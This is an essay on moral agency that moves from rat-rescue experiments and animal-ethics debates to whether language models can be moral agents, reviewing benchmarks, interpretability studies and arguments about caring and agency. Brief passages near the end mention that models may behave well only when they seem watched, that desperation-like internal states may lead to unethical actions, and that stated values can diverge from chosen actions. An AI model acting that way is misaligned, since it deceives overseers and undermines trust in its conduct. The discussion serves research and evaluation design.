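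By the end, 23 of the 30 free rats with a trapped cagemate were opening the restrainer door within minutes. Only 5 of the 40 control rats did so. Their restrainers were empty or contained a toy rat, and 12 of the rats with an empty restrainer had a cagemate on the other side of a perforated screen. Learning to free a cagemate took about a week. At first the rats froze when the door fell over, but they later stopped freezing and settled on pushing the door up with their heads. This suggests that they were opening it on purpose and not just bumping into it.

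Another nine rats faced two restrainers, one holding their cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. Once they had learned to open the restrainers, they opened both about equally quickly. On average, each rat ate 3.5 of the chips and its freed cagemate ate the other 1.5, whereas rats with no trapped cagemate ate nearly all five. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues describe this as sharing, though the freed rat could have helped itself. Still, it is striking that the free rats didn't prioritize the chocolate over freeing their cagemates.

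Another explanation is that rats open the door because they like company. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues changed the arena so that the trapped rat could escape only into a separate section. Nine free rats kept releasing their cagemates for weeks, but eventually stopped opening the restrainer when it was empty. However, all nine had already spent twelve days in the original arena, where opening the door brought them company. The sight of a trapped cagemate may have kept prompting a behavior they first learned for that reward.

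Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014), in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain “rescue” behavior in rats*, used a modified version of the experiment to argue that rats may free trapped companions because they want social contact. Later results conflict. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which rats didn't help if they couldn't meet afterwards and another in which they helped anyway. Other experimenters found that trapped rats often went back into the restrainer voluntarily, so it is unclear how much it distressed them.

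Habit seems to play a part too. According to *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that had grown used to freeing others kept opening the box when it was empty. But habit can't explain everything. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), rats trained beforehand to open the door opened it more often and sooner for a cagemate than for an empty restrainer.

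Rats will also release a rat that is standing in water, which some researchers took as further evidence of empathy. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues (2017), in *Does a rat release a soaked conspecific due to empathy?*, concluded instead that the rats did this because they were attracted to the released rat's company and to being near the pool.

*Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues, including Ben-Ami Bartal, 2026) reports the most informative new experiment. A perforated divider kept the rats apart after each release, so opening the door never brought them together. Nine of 16 rats still learned to free the trapped one, while none of the eight rats with an empty restrainer learned to open it. In a second group, 31 of 56 rats came to open the door regularly. The trapped rat was also further from the other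 rat after its release, so a rat that only wanted company would have done better to leave the door shut.

These rats freed strangers of an unfamiliar strain about as often as cagemates, although a real difference would be easy to miss in groups this small. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014) had reported that, in the original arena, rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of another, unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. The two results would be compatible if rats are willing to free a strange-looking rat but not to share an arena with it.

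So a desire for company probably isn't the whole explanation. It is harder to tell whether the free rats want to end the trapped rat's distress or their own, and Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues accept that it could be either. A rat that wanted only to end its own distress would be like Silas, who helped people in order to stop an itch. Experimenters could test this by letting the free rat leave for a quiet box where it could no longer see, hear or smell its cagemate, which would be like offering Silas a cream.

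Researchers can also watch what the animal does after opening the door. In *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice*, some genetically altered mice opened the door and then were aggressive towards the cagemate or uninterested in it, which hardly looks like concern. Newen and colleagues think that rats have a variant of empathy that falls short of the full human kind, and doubt that more experiments will ever show that rats have either full human empathy or none at all.

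### Acting for a reason without answering for it

Suppose a rat does open the door because its cagemate is suffering. The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that an animal like this can act for a moral reason without being responsible for what it does. In his 2012 book *Can Animals Be Moral?*, he calls it a *moral subject*. As Simoneau-Gilbert explains, a moral subject must meet three requirements:

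- It is sensitive to what is good or bad about a situation.
- Its reactions can be correct or mistaken.
- They come from a reliable mechanism, so one lucky reaction isn't enough.

The difficulty is that a rat can't think that suffering is bad. Rowlands answers with the example of his dog Hugo, who likes to chase squirrels. Hugo may have no concept of a squirrel, but he can believe that the chaseable thing is up in the tree, and he is right if a squirrel is there. His belief *tracks* a truth that he can't formulate in our terms. Similarly, a rat's distress at its cagemate's distress can track the truth that the cagemate's suffering is bad.

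Rowlands won't call such animals moral agents because he thinks moral agents are open to praise and blame. He imagines a court trying a pig called Babe for stealing a neighbour's turnips. Sentencing Babe to death would be silly, and ordering a flogging on the grounds that pigs are only partly responsible would be just as silly.

Simoneau-Gilbert replies that a being can be morally responsible without being fit to stand trial. Limited understanding also makes a being responsible for fewer things, rather than reducing its punishment for everything. In an example she borrows from Paul Shapiro, it makes sense to hold a four-year-old responsible for hitting his sister, but not for loudly pointing out a disabled person in the street if he doesn't know that this could hurt anyone. Babe presumably doesn't know that the turnips belong to somebody, so she isn't responsible for taking them at all. This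 is a good reply to the story about the court, but it leaves open whether Babe understands anything well enough to be responsible for it.

### Empathy without mind-reading

Someone might doubt that a rat can respond to its cagemate's suffering at all, since it may be unable to work out what other rats think and feel. Psychologists call this ability mind-reading. Susana Monsó, who follows Rowlands in calling animals moral subjects, argues that empathy can be moral without it. In her view, it is enough that:

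1. the animal can detect the behaviour that goes with distress
2. a reliable mechanism makes it feel an emotion directed at that behaviour
3. the emotion includes an urge to change the situation
4. the emotion and the urge track a moral truth, such as that this creature's distress is bad.

The behavior of young children gives her view some support. They comfort each other well before they firmly grasp, at five or six, how other people's beliefs and feelings can differ from their own. It would be strange to deny that a toddler who hugs a crying friend is showing empathy.

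But an emotion directed at distress *behaviour* may be the wrong kind. A passenger on a long flight may find a baby's crying unbearable and badly want it to stop without caring about the baby. Simoneau-Gilbert raises a related objection with the example of a dog that hears two children shrieking with joy in a lake and jumps in to rescue them. The dog is mistaken, but it is hard to see how if its emotion is only about the shrieks, since the shrieks were real. She concludes that the emotion must be about another individual who is suffering, and thinks that an animal can recognise suffering from its outward signs without any sophisticated mind-reading.

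This improves on Monsó's account, and it also shows how much the rat experiments leave open. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues doubted that the free rats were acting to silence their cagemates, because only about 15% of the recordings they sampled contained alarm calls. The rats therefore differ from the passenger in one respect, but a rat could still find the sight or smell of a trapped cagemate unpleasant.

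### What stepping back adds

Korsgaard would say that none of this has much to do with morality. In her view, a frightened animal runs because it is aware of something as a thing to avoid. A person can also be aware *that* her fear is inclining her to run, so she can ask whether it gives her a good reason to. Korsgaard thinks that only a being with this ability can do right or wrong, and that it makes people different in kind from other animals. The rat may be kind, but on her view it never asks whether its cagemate's distress is a reason to open the door.

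The primatologist Frans de Waal objected that human morality grew out of social instincts we share with other animals, and that it makes no sense to call only the top of a tower a tower. But Simoneau-Gilbert, following the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick, points out that Korsgaard can accept everything de Waal says about evolution. She is asking what moral agency is, and a new ability can develop from older ones that lack its distinctive feature.

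Rowlands attacks Korsgaard's view more directly, by questioning whether examining our motives gives us control over them. People often examine a motive, reject it and act on it anyway, as most people who have tried to give up smoking know. Critics of the Kantian view, including Rowlands, also argue roughly that it leads to a regress. Suppose you have no control when an impulse you haven't examined moves you. If you examine the impulse, you reach a verdict, but the verdict is another state of mind that moves you. Either you must examine the verdict too, then your verdict on that, and so on without end, or something you haven't examined can move you without taking away your control. If that is possible, it isn't obvious why a rat's concern for its cagemate couldn't do the same.

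A Kantian can reply that reflection makes a difference even if it doesn't give us perfect control. Suppose a nurse gives a woman an injection, the woman cries out, and her dog bites the nurse. The dog noticed her pain and acted to stop it. Her husband may feel the same impulse to protect her, but he can ask whether her pain is a good reason to attack the nurse, and remember that the injection will help. A trainer could teach the dog to tolerate nurses, but its restraint would then come from the trainer's reasoning rather than its own.

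So the dog has no way to find out that its concern has misled it. Reflection can mislead too, as it did Huckleberry Finn, but an agent that could never examine its impulses would depend on luck or a trainer to have good ones.

### Can newborn babies be moral agents?

Simoneau-Gilbert thinks Korsgaard and Rowlands are both wrong to look for a threshold that a being must cross to become a moral agent. She divides the relevant capacities into *epistemic* capacities, which give a being access to moral facts, and *self-control* capacities, which let it behave accordingly. Each can be more or less sophisticated, and she argues that empathy contributes to both.

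On her account, an animal that feels bad because another is suffering has access to the fact that the suffering is bad, even if it has no concept of badness. If it can also tell that someone is causing the suffering on purpose, it has access to what makes the act wrong. Empathy helps with self-control when a strong dog notices how a weaker playmate is feeling and holds back.

Simoneau-Gilbert's main argument against thresholds is about children. Studies suggest that most children under nine treat the rule against harming people outside their own group more like a convention than a moral rule. If so, few of them can see moral rules as binding on everyone, as Korsgaard requires, and on her view a five-year-old who comforts a classmate isn't doing anything moral. Simoneau-Gilbert doubts that Korsgaard could ever say when somebody meets this standard, even if she raised or lowered it. Rowlands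 has the same trouble saying when a child stops being a moral subject and becomes a moral agent, and he concedes that the difference may be one of degree.

The lack of an exact moment isn't a serious problem by itself. Some people can read and others can't, even though nobody can name the day on which a child learned to read. The case of the five-year-old is a bigger problem for Korsgaard, because it is hard to believe that morality has nothing to do with why the child helps.

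But Simoneau-Gilbert's own view has a consequence at least as hard to believe. Newborn babies can catch other people's distress, so she counts them as moral agents of the lowest degree, though she doubts that we should hold them responsible. It seems more natural to say that babies have something they will need to become moral agents. Similarly, a baby who can hear the difference between two notes has an ability relevant to playing the violin, but does not yet play the violin even to a small degree.

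Simoneau-Gilbert can call babies moral agents only because she separates moral agency from moral responsibility. That is a legitimate way to use the term, but it means that she and Rowlands disagree less than they seem to. Both think that many animals are sensitive to what is bad about suffering, which she calls a low degree of moral agency and he calls being a moral subject. They still disagree about whether animals can be responsible for anything, and on this question she bases her argument on how animals treat one another.

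### Complaints between animals

In *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi treats moral agents as beings that take part in practices of holding one another responsible. In work on animals that Simoneau-Gilbert summarises, Behdadi argues that dogs and their relatives do this when they play. If a dog protests at a hard bite and its playmate eases off, they have exchanged something like a complaint and an apology. On this view, taking part is what matters, so we don't have to ask whether either dog can reflect on its motives.

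The ethologist Marc Bekoff's fieldwork on coyotes suggests what such practices might achieve. Coyotes use special signals to show that they want to play. Some young coyotes gave these signals and then attacked in earnest, and they lost their playmates and eventually their place in the group. But the other coyotes may have avoided them only to keep from being bitten, without blaming them.

Simoneau-Gilbert argues that animals' anger amounts to blame, because it expresses expectations about how others *ought* to treat them. Sceptics say that animals are only frustrated when others don't behave as they predicted. She replies that adult chimpanzees let youngsters under about four get away with almost anything, including jumping on a dominant male's back. Chimpanzees at a Florida sanctuary were similarly tolerant of Knuckles, who has cerebral palsy. This suggests they make allowances for those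 who don't know any better.

It may also suggest only that adult chimpanzees know what youngsters are like. Adults that expect a youngster to jump on their backs won't be surprised when it does, and the sceptics' theory predicts that they won't get angry either. We would learn more from a chimpanzee that could predict an adult's bad behaviour and still got angry about it every time.

The dog that eases off may just want the game to continue, like Semler's toddler, who shared his toys only to get playmates. To find out whether the dog recognises a complaint, we would have to see whether it also eases off when the game is over and it has nothing to gain.

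Behdadi distinguishes two roles in these exchanges, the *addressor*, who makes a complaint, and the *addressee*, who is a proper target for one. A puppy might protest at rough treatment long before anyone could reasonably blame it for anything, yet we often assume that a being that can't be an addressee can't be an addressor either. Behdadi thinks we should regard every moral patient as an addressor, because otherwise we are likely to overlook morally important facts about them. This is good advice, but it doesn't show that the puppy is making a moral claim, because Behdadi recommends the attitude whatever capacities the patient has.

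### Degrees or kinds

If a rat opens the door because its cagemate is suffering, attunement and concern seem to be enough to meet the middle one of Haksar's three standards, which requires only that it act on an altruistic impulse. Rowlands can reasonably say that the rat acted for a moral reason. But this isn't enough to make the rat responsible. If a man hears a friend shouting from a locked cellar and walks on, the friend can ask him the next day why he didn't open the door, and he can come to see that he should have. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a rat could come to see anything like that about a cagemate it left trapped the day before.

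Baďurová (2024), in *Animals and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that moral agency comes in both degrees and kinds. This seems right, because the capacities involved come in degrees but aren't all of one kind. De Waal tells of a bonobo called Kuni who found a stunned bird, carried it to the top of a tree, spread its wings and sent it into the air. Kuni seems to have understood a good deal about what a bird needs, and certainly more than the dog at the lake understood about the children, but she may not have cared any more than the dog did. It would be hard to place the two on a single scale of moral agency, and harder still to include a callous human adult who understands far more than either and cares less.

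The ability to answer a complaint also comes in degrees, at least while children are acquiring it. But having more of one capacity doesn't make up for lacking another. If the dog cared twice as much about its owner, it would still bite the nurse. This is a reason to think of moral subjects as a different kind of being and not as weak moral agents. Semler wouldn't even count them as deontic agents, meaning beings whose actions can be wrong, unless they had moral concepts.

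## Do language models meet the criteria?

Language models seem able to reason about whether an action is a good idea, but it is much less clear that they care about the people it affects, or about anything else. If you ask a model whether to hurt someone, it will give reasons against it, consider your objections and apologise if it misunderstood you. The dog that bit the nurse, by contrast, cared about its owner but couldn't ask whether biting was a good idea.

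Language models learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train them further to give answers that people rate highly. A model could therefore learn to sound like a moral agent without being one, so it is hard to tell what a good answer shows.

A chatbot passes Floridi and Sanders's test, which is broad enough that a spam filter also passes. If moral agents must be conscious, language models qualify only if they have experiences, and there is no agreed way to find out whether they do. Whether models meet the other criteria depends on what they notice, what motivates them, and whether they act at all.

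### The facsimile problem

By 2024, American adults were rating GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in the journal *Nature* that results like this don't establish moral competence. They call one obstacle the *facsimile problem*. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that a language model's design doesn't guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. A model that tells you to keep a promise may be responding to the promise or reproducing what people usually write about promises. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds that a facsimile would lack underlying stable commitments.

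The Blockhead twin was a perfect facsimile, but nobody could build one. A facsimile that somebody could build would be imperfect, so it ought to slip up somewhere. Haas and colleagues want researchers to look for the slips, with tests designed to show that a model is *not* competent. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at the university where their co-author Joshua May teaches, describes three kinds:

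- *Unfamiliar cases.* Models have read the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them, so testers need new ones that make the obvious answer wrong. One example involves artificial insemination and a man who is both a child's father and its half-brother, as he would be if his own father were the donor. A model that matched this to the nearest familiar case might object to incest, although nobody has slept with a relative.
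- *Rewording.* The same question should get the same answer in a different format. In one study, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.
- *Changed details.* Some changes should affect the answer and others shouldn't. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and it is no better on a Monday than on a Tuesday.

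Haas and colleagues don't think a well-designed test can solve every problem, because moral standards also differ between cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty, that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and may not have a settled one of its own.

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari et al., 2025), an early adversarial test of this kind, asked models to pick the moral of a fable from a list that included tempting wrong answers. The best models rejected their own earlier answers in roughly 20% of cases, depending on how the researchers framed the choice. People contradict themselves too, and newer models may do better, but a reader who understood the fable shouldn't change their mind that often because of the framing.

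A model's written reasoning can defend a biased answer without mentioning what biased it, so asking for an explanation is not enough. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* suggests challenging the explanation step by step, using the critical questions that go with each type of argument. If a model's argument for taking a drug is that a doctor recommends it, you could ask whether the doctor is an expert on that drug and whether other experts agree. A facsimile of reasoning should fail when you challenge the steps it relies on. This is a good idea, but models have also been trained on many replies to critical questions, so a facsimile might still pass.

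### Noticing what matters

Most moral tests give the model a case in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. In a typical one, Emma reviews gadgets online and must decide whether to criticise a product that might harm people. The story contains almost no irrelevant details.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how much this helps. In the first, six models and a group of lay people responded to 12 published cases, including Emma's. Their responses listed the morally relevant features, explained how important each was and why, reached a conclusion, and identified what further information would be useful. Then 590 judges compared the responses in pairs. Four of the six models did better than the lay people at identifying the morally relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any part of the task. The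 advantage was modest, since even the best model at identifying these features, GPT-4o, would have beaten a lay response only about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 new cases with irrelevant details and without morally loaded words. The 586 judges rated three of the six models worse than lay people at identifying what mattered. One of the three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had beaten lay people in the first experiment but would now win only about 41% of comparisons with them. The models still did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions. Professional moral philosophers did no better than lay people at any of the tasks.

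In both experiments, however, the judges compared each model's first answer with the best of four to six lay answers to the same case, rather than with a typical one. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less damning. The result about philosophers is also ambiguous, because the judges weren't philosophers and may not have valued what the philosophers noticed.

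Newer models seem to be much less affected by irrelevant details. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, July 2026) tested eight of them on MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short cases. The researchers checked whether a model's list of morally relevant features stayed the same when they added an unrelated story, irrelevant details or somebody else's chat history. They did not judge whether the answers were good.

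A program scored how similar in meaning the lists were, with 1 as a perfect match. Lists for unrelated cases averaged about 0.61, which served as a baseline. Lists for the same case with and without noise averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content stayed much the same. A tiny older model scored near or below the baseline in several conditions, so the method can detect failures.

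Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could score well by giving the same vague list every time, as a horoscope does. Their floor partly deals with this, because such a model's lists for unrelated cases would also be nearly identical. Averaging is a bigger problem. Suppose a model lists ten features of a hospital case, and noise makes it omit the patient's refusal of treatment. If the other nine features still match at 0.86 and the missing one scores 0.61, the average only falls to about 0.84, which still looks good even though the refusal may matter more than the other nine features together.

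*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict MORPH-1K. In this study, models read a short story before making a moral choice, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). When the right choice was obvious, unpleasant stories made one small model about 30 percentage points less likely to make it. Much of this drop seems to come from adding any story at all, because unpleasant stories lowered the figure by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did.

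The MORPH-1K researchers used these same stories, so the stories can't explain the difference. Differences between the models explain some of it. Shaw and colleagues mainly tested small models, which had to answer immediately in this experiment. The effects were smaller in GPT-4.1, the largest model they tested. Kilov and colleagues used large, recent models and let them reason at length. But reasoning doesn't always help. One small model reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood because of an untidy roommate, who appeared only in the irrelevant story.

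The studies also measured different things. MORPH-1K looked at what models list as relevant, while the distractor study looked at how likely they are to choose an action, which depends both on what they notice and on whether it affects their choice. The same model could therefore do well in the first study and badly in the second, just as someone who has slept badly might notice as much as usual about a stranger in trouble but be less inclined to stop.

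Being easily swayed by irrelevant details of a situation doesn't rule out moral agency either. Some experiments have found that people are less helpful near a noisy lawnmower and more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls. Critics dispute these findings, but even if the findings are correct, people still count as moral agents.

A more serious limitation is that the MORPH-1K researchers *asked* the models to list what was morally relevant. The diner who didn't notice that a guest had gone quiet might well have noticed if somebody had asked him to list everything morally important. Semler argues that a system is sensitive to moral considerations only if it can notice them without being asked while it does another task, such as helping with code for a user who wants to break into a website. Semler thought that chatbots could already do this to some extent by early 2025. To test this properly,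 researchers could ask a model to tidy up a care home's spreadsheet in which one resident has had no medication for a week, and check whether its reply mentions the missed medication.

Joris Graff thinks that AI systems can't have the required sensitivity even in principle. As Semler summarises the argument, people can tell what matters in a new situation because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. AI systems lack this shared practical experience, so they might miss what matters or weigh it strangely. Semler doesn't think the barrier is that strong.

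The results from MORPH-1K are weak evidence against Graff's prediction. One of the models tested wrote the cases and another supplied the themes, so the cases were probably not very strange to them. It is also unclear how much of a form of life can be learned from reading about it, and models have read more about social experiences, such as embarrassment at a dinner party, than any person has. For Graff's argument to hold, there must be some situation in which reading isn't enough, and the spreadsheet would be a better place to look for one than another set of short stories.

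### Looking inside the models

Since the same answer could come from moral reasoning or from imitation, it helps to look at how models produce their answers. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (November 2026), Liga, Yu and Magnini examined whether 14 fairly small models have parts specific to moral judgement, or whether they judge moral wrongs such as theft with the same parts they use to judge bad manners.

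They wrote pairs of short phrases. In a moral pair, one phrase was about comforting a crying child at the playground and the other about mocking the child. Other pairs involved different standards, such as greeting or avoiding your host at a party, and checking or forgetting your tent before a camping trip. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 that the raters had classified as intended. The main experiment works like this:

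1. Give the model the worse phrase, followed by "is morally", and record how strongly it prefers words like "right" to words like "wrong".
2. Run it again, but replace the output of one small component with what that component produced for the better phrase. The components are *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier words.
3. If the verdict changes, that head helped to produce it. Repeat this for every head in the model.

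In each model, Liga and colleagues had already identified ten heads that seemed to handle moral judgements. These heads contributed as large a share to judgements about manners, prudence, taste and evidence as they did to moral ones. On 400 sentences from an existing ethics test, removing them typically reduced the difference between the model's ratings of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

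The researchers also looked at *features*, patterns of internal activity that often seem to correspond to ideas. The features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally". They were almost as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a phrase about cruelty that contained the word, and much less active when the word was removed from the phrase about cruelty.

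The models may still know what morality is. When asked which standard a phrase concerned, each model agreed with the human raters 81 to 92% of the time. Information about the standard also had a small effect on the models' verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, interfering with the internal direction associated with moral words weakened moral judgements by 2 to 11%, and other judgements less or not at all.

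A language model could still be a moral agent if it had only a general capacity for judging conduct, with no separate system for moral judgement. Psychologists disagree about whether people have such a system, but people count as moral agents either way. When offenders with psychopathy treated hitting a classmate and wearing pyjamas to school alike, their answers were worrying regardless of which parts of their brains produced them.

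So the study is mainly a warning against taking a "moral" component in a model as evidence of moral competence. It can't show how a much larger model decides what to do after reasoning about a problem for several pages.

### Describing concern, acting on it and having it

A moral agent may also need things to matter to it, or need regard for others. A model could say it cares about someone, act accordingly even to its own disadvantage, or actually care about them, and evidence of one isn't necessarily evidence of another.

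Language models can easily describe concern. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. At the early stages people want to avoid punishment, and at the last two they appeal to principles that go beyond their own society's rules. Most people don't reach those last stages, but the models overwhelmingly talked like people who had, regardless of their size or the prompt. Some models gave justifications that didn't match the actions they chose. Shaw and colleagues mention other studies that found a similar gap between the values models state and those their actions suggest.

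To test whether a model acts on concern, we would want an experiment like the one in which monkeys went without food to spare another monkey electric shocks. A model has no obvious equivalent of food to give up, but the closest may be success at its task. For example, a model told to cut a company's delivery costs might find that the cheapest plan leaves a driver no time to sleep. If it chooses a more expensive plan for that reason, it has put the driver ahead of its goal.

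Even rejecting the plan might not be a sacrifice, because developers train models to avoid harmful actions and the training may have rewarded that choice. To find out, researchers would need situations that the training didn't cover. They would also need to vary what is at stake for the driver and for the task, and check that the model doesn't behave well only when there are signs that it is being watched.

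There is some evidence that models have internal states that work a little like emotions. Shaw and colleagues report that in 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and others found representations that tend to become active in situations people associate with a particular emotion. Representations related to desperation may lead models to act unethically, which would mean that these states affect what a model does as well as how it talks.

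This is still far from the pattern of emotions that Helm thinks caring involves. Researchers would have to show that a model's states form such a pattern around one person, such as the driver, and that the pattern guides what the model does for him. If *Artificial Persons* is right that regard for others needn't be felt, this evidence could be enough. Anyone who thinks regard must be felt will also want to know whether the model is conscious.

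Some developers say they want their models to be good. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, expresses the hope that Claude will be a good, wise and virtuous agent. A company's hopes aren't evidence that it has succeeded, but they do tell us something about the training. Training a model to have a good character may make it more likely to respond to people's interests, but it also makes it more likely to *sound* as though it does. The panel faced the same difficulty when it learned about TJ's training.

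### Whether a model acts at all

Semler judged that the AI systems of early 2025 weren't moral agents, or even agents, because they had none of the beliefs, desires and intentions that intentional action requires.

One way to decide whether something has beliefs and desires comes from Dennett. On the version that Semler finds most plausible, a thing has them if crediting it with them is a useful way to explain and predict what it does. If Jamie buys avocados, it helps to know that she wants to make guacamole. Semler thinks that this approach explains very little about a chatbot:

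- Its apparent beliefs were unstable. Rewording a question in a way that didn't affect its meaning could produce a very different answer.
- It didn't commit itself to anything. In a game of twenty questions, a person picks an object and sticks to it. If you asked a chatbot to reveal its object several times, it would name a different one each time.
- Its training often predicted its behaviour better. Models were better at putting words in alphabetical order than in reverse order, probably because the first task is much more common online.

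Semler also considers the view that mental states are internal representations of the world, and doubts that language models had the right kind of representations, because they learned from text alone and reasoned badly about anything unfamiliar.

Several of these premises are out of date. Current models use tools, work on a task for hours and reason through problems that the models of 2024 could not have solved. A model repairing a program, for example, may run a test, see that it failed, work out why and try something else. An observer can predict its next move much better by asking what it is trying to do than by considering which words tend to follow which. By Semler's standard, this is a good reason to say that the model has goals and beliefs, at least while it is working. A model that can make private notes can also write down its object before the game of twenty questions begins.

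The concern about instability still partly applies. The MORPH-1K results suggest that large models now track the same moral considerations through a good deal of noise, but this doesn't show that they give the same verdict however a question is worded. Many models now also handle images and sound. Semler anticipated this and doubted it would help if models treated images as just another kind of text, so Semler's objection here was never mainly about what models could do.

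Most models still don't learn permanently from their conversations, because their internal settings stay fixed after training. Semler thinks this rules them out as genuine agents. But a man with severe amnesia, who forgets every conversation within the hour, can still tell a deliberate lie. His amnesia matters more to whether he can answer for the lie, because he won't remember it if you complain the next day. A model without a record of the conversation has the same limitation.

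Semler also argued that models lacked moral understanding, which involves being able to explain why something is wrong and apply the explanation to similar cases. The evidence was mostly about reasoning in general. Models failed at problems with several steps and often abandoned correct answers when a user objected with a bad argument. Models can now reason through several steps, so anyone who denies that they understand morality needs evidence about moral cases. The adversarial tests that Haas and colleagues propose could provide it.

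Another of Semler's arguments applies however clever the models are. A chatbot avoids sexist answers because people gave such answers low ratings during training. If people had rated sexist answers highly, it would produce them. Semler compares the chatbot to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him, which is a reason to keep quiet but not a moral one.

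The comparison isn't quite fair, because the man is thinking about the women's reaction when he decides not to tell the joke, whereas the model was rated earlier, during training. Like a child who was trained to say sorry, the model should be judged by what it responds to now, which might be people's interests or whatever a rater would have liked.

Semler replies, reasonably, that children grow up and learn to question what they were taught. It isn't clear that models can do this. They can write criticism of their training, but there is plenty of such criticism for them to copy. It would be stronger evidence if a good argument persuaded a model that one of its habits was unfair, and the model then dropped the habit in a new situation where nobody mentioned it. The model would also have to resist bad arguments for dropping its better habits. For most models, unlike children, the lesson would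 last only as long as the conversation or the notes they keep.

Paul Formosa and colleagues reached a similar verdict in 2025, arguing that AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within objectives people set in advance and can't reflect critically on themselves. They allowed that a future system might be a limited kind of moral agent without being conscious. Their point about objectives looks weaker now that models work out their own intermediate steps toward goals described in ordinary language. The experiments on noticing don't rebut their point about critical reflection, which is close to Semler's reply.

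### Trusting a model without deciding what it is

Some researchers are more interested in whether language models are competent enough to use than in whether they are moral agents. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, say that existing tests focus too much on whether a model's judgements match people's, although models increasingly give moral advice and make decisions themselves. The MORPH-1K paper defines moral competence as the ability to identify what is morally relevant in a situation and reason from it to a sensible conclusion about what to do. The definition doesn't mention blame, feelings or consciousness. Haas and colleagues also have practical uses in mind, such as deciding who gets an organ transplant.

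This approach makes sense for a hospital, which needs to know whether a program will notice that a patient has refused treatment. The hospital can find that out without deciding whether the program would deserve blame for missing it. But the approach doesn't avoid every argument about definitions. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that researchers have built their tests around different ideas of moral competence and have reached different conclusions about what models can do.

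Semler objects that competence isn't enough. In Semler's example, an executive must decide which of two employees to fire but doesn't have time to make the decision herself. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager or use an AI system. Tossing a coin would be wrong partly because it is unreliable and partly because a coin isn't a moral agent. A very accurate AI system would solve the first problem but not the second. Semler argues that when the stakes are high, it is wrong to hand the decision to something that isn't a moral agent, because this replaces a moral action with mere behaviour.

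This objection has some merit. An employee who has lost her job may want to know that somebody considered her case and can answer for the decision. But choosing to use the system is still a moral action, and Camilla can answer for it. If she also reads the system's reasons and is willing to overrule it, it is hard to see what the employee has lost. The objection is stronger if Camilla simply forwards the result, though then we might blame her for not caring enough, whether or not the system is a moral agent.

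Even people who only want to know whether a model is safe to use need to consider why it behaves well. A hospital can test a program on a few thousand cases, but will eventually use it on a case unlike any of them. If the program stopped treatment in the tests because the patients had refused, it will probably also stop for a patient who refuses in an unusual way, such as by pulling out a drip, but if it was only responding to the phrase "I refuse", it may continue treatment.
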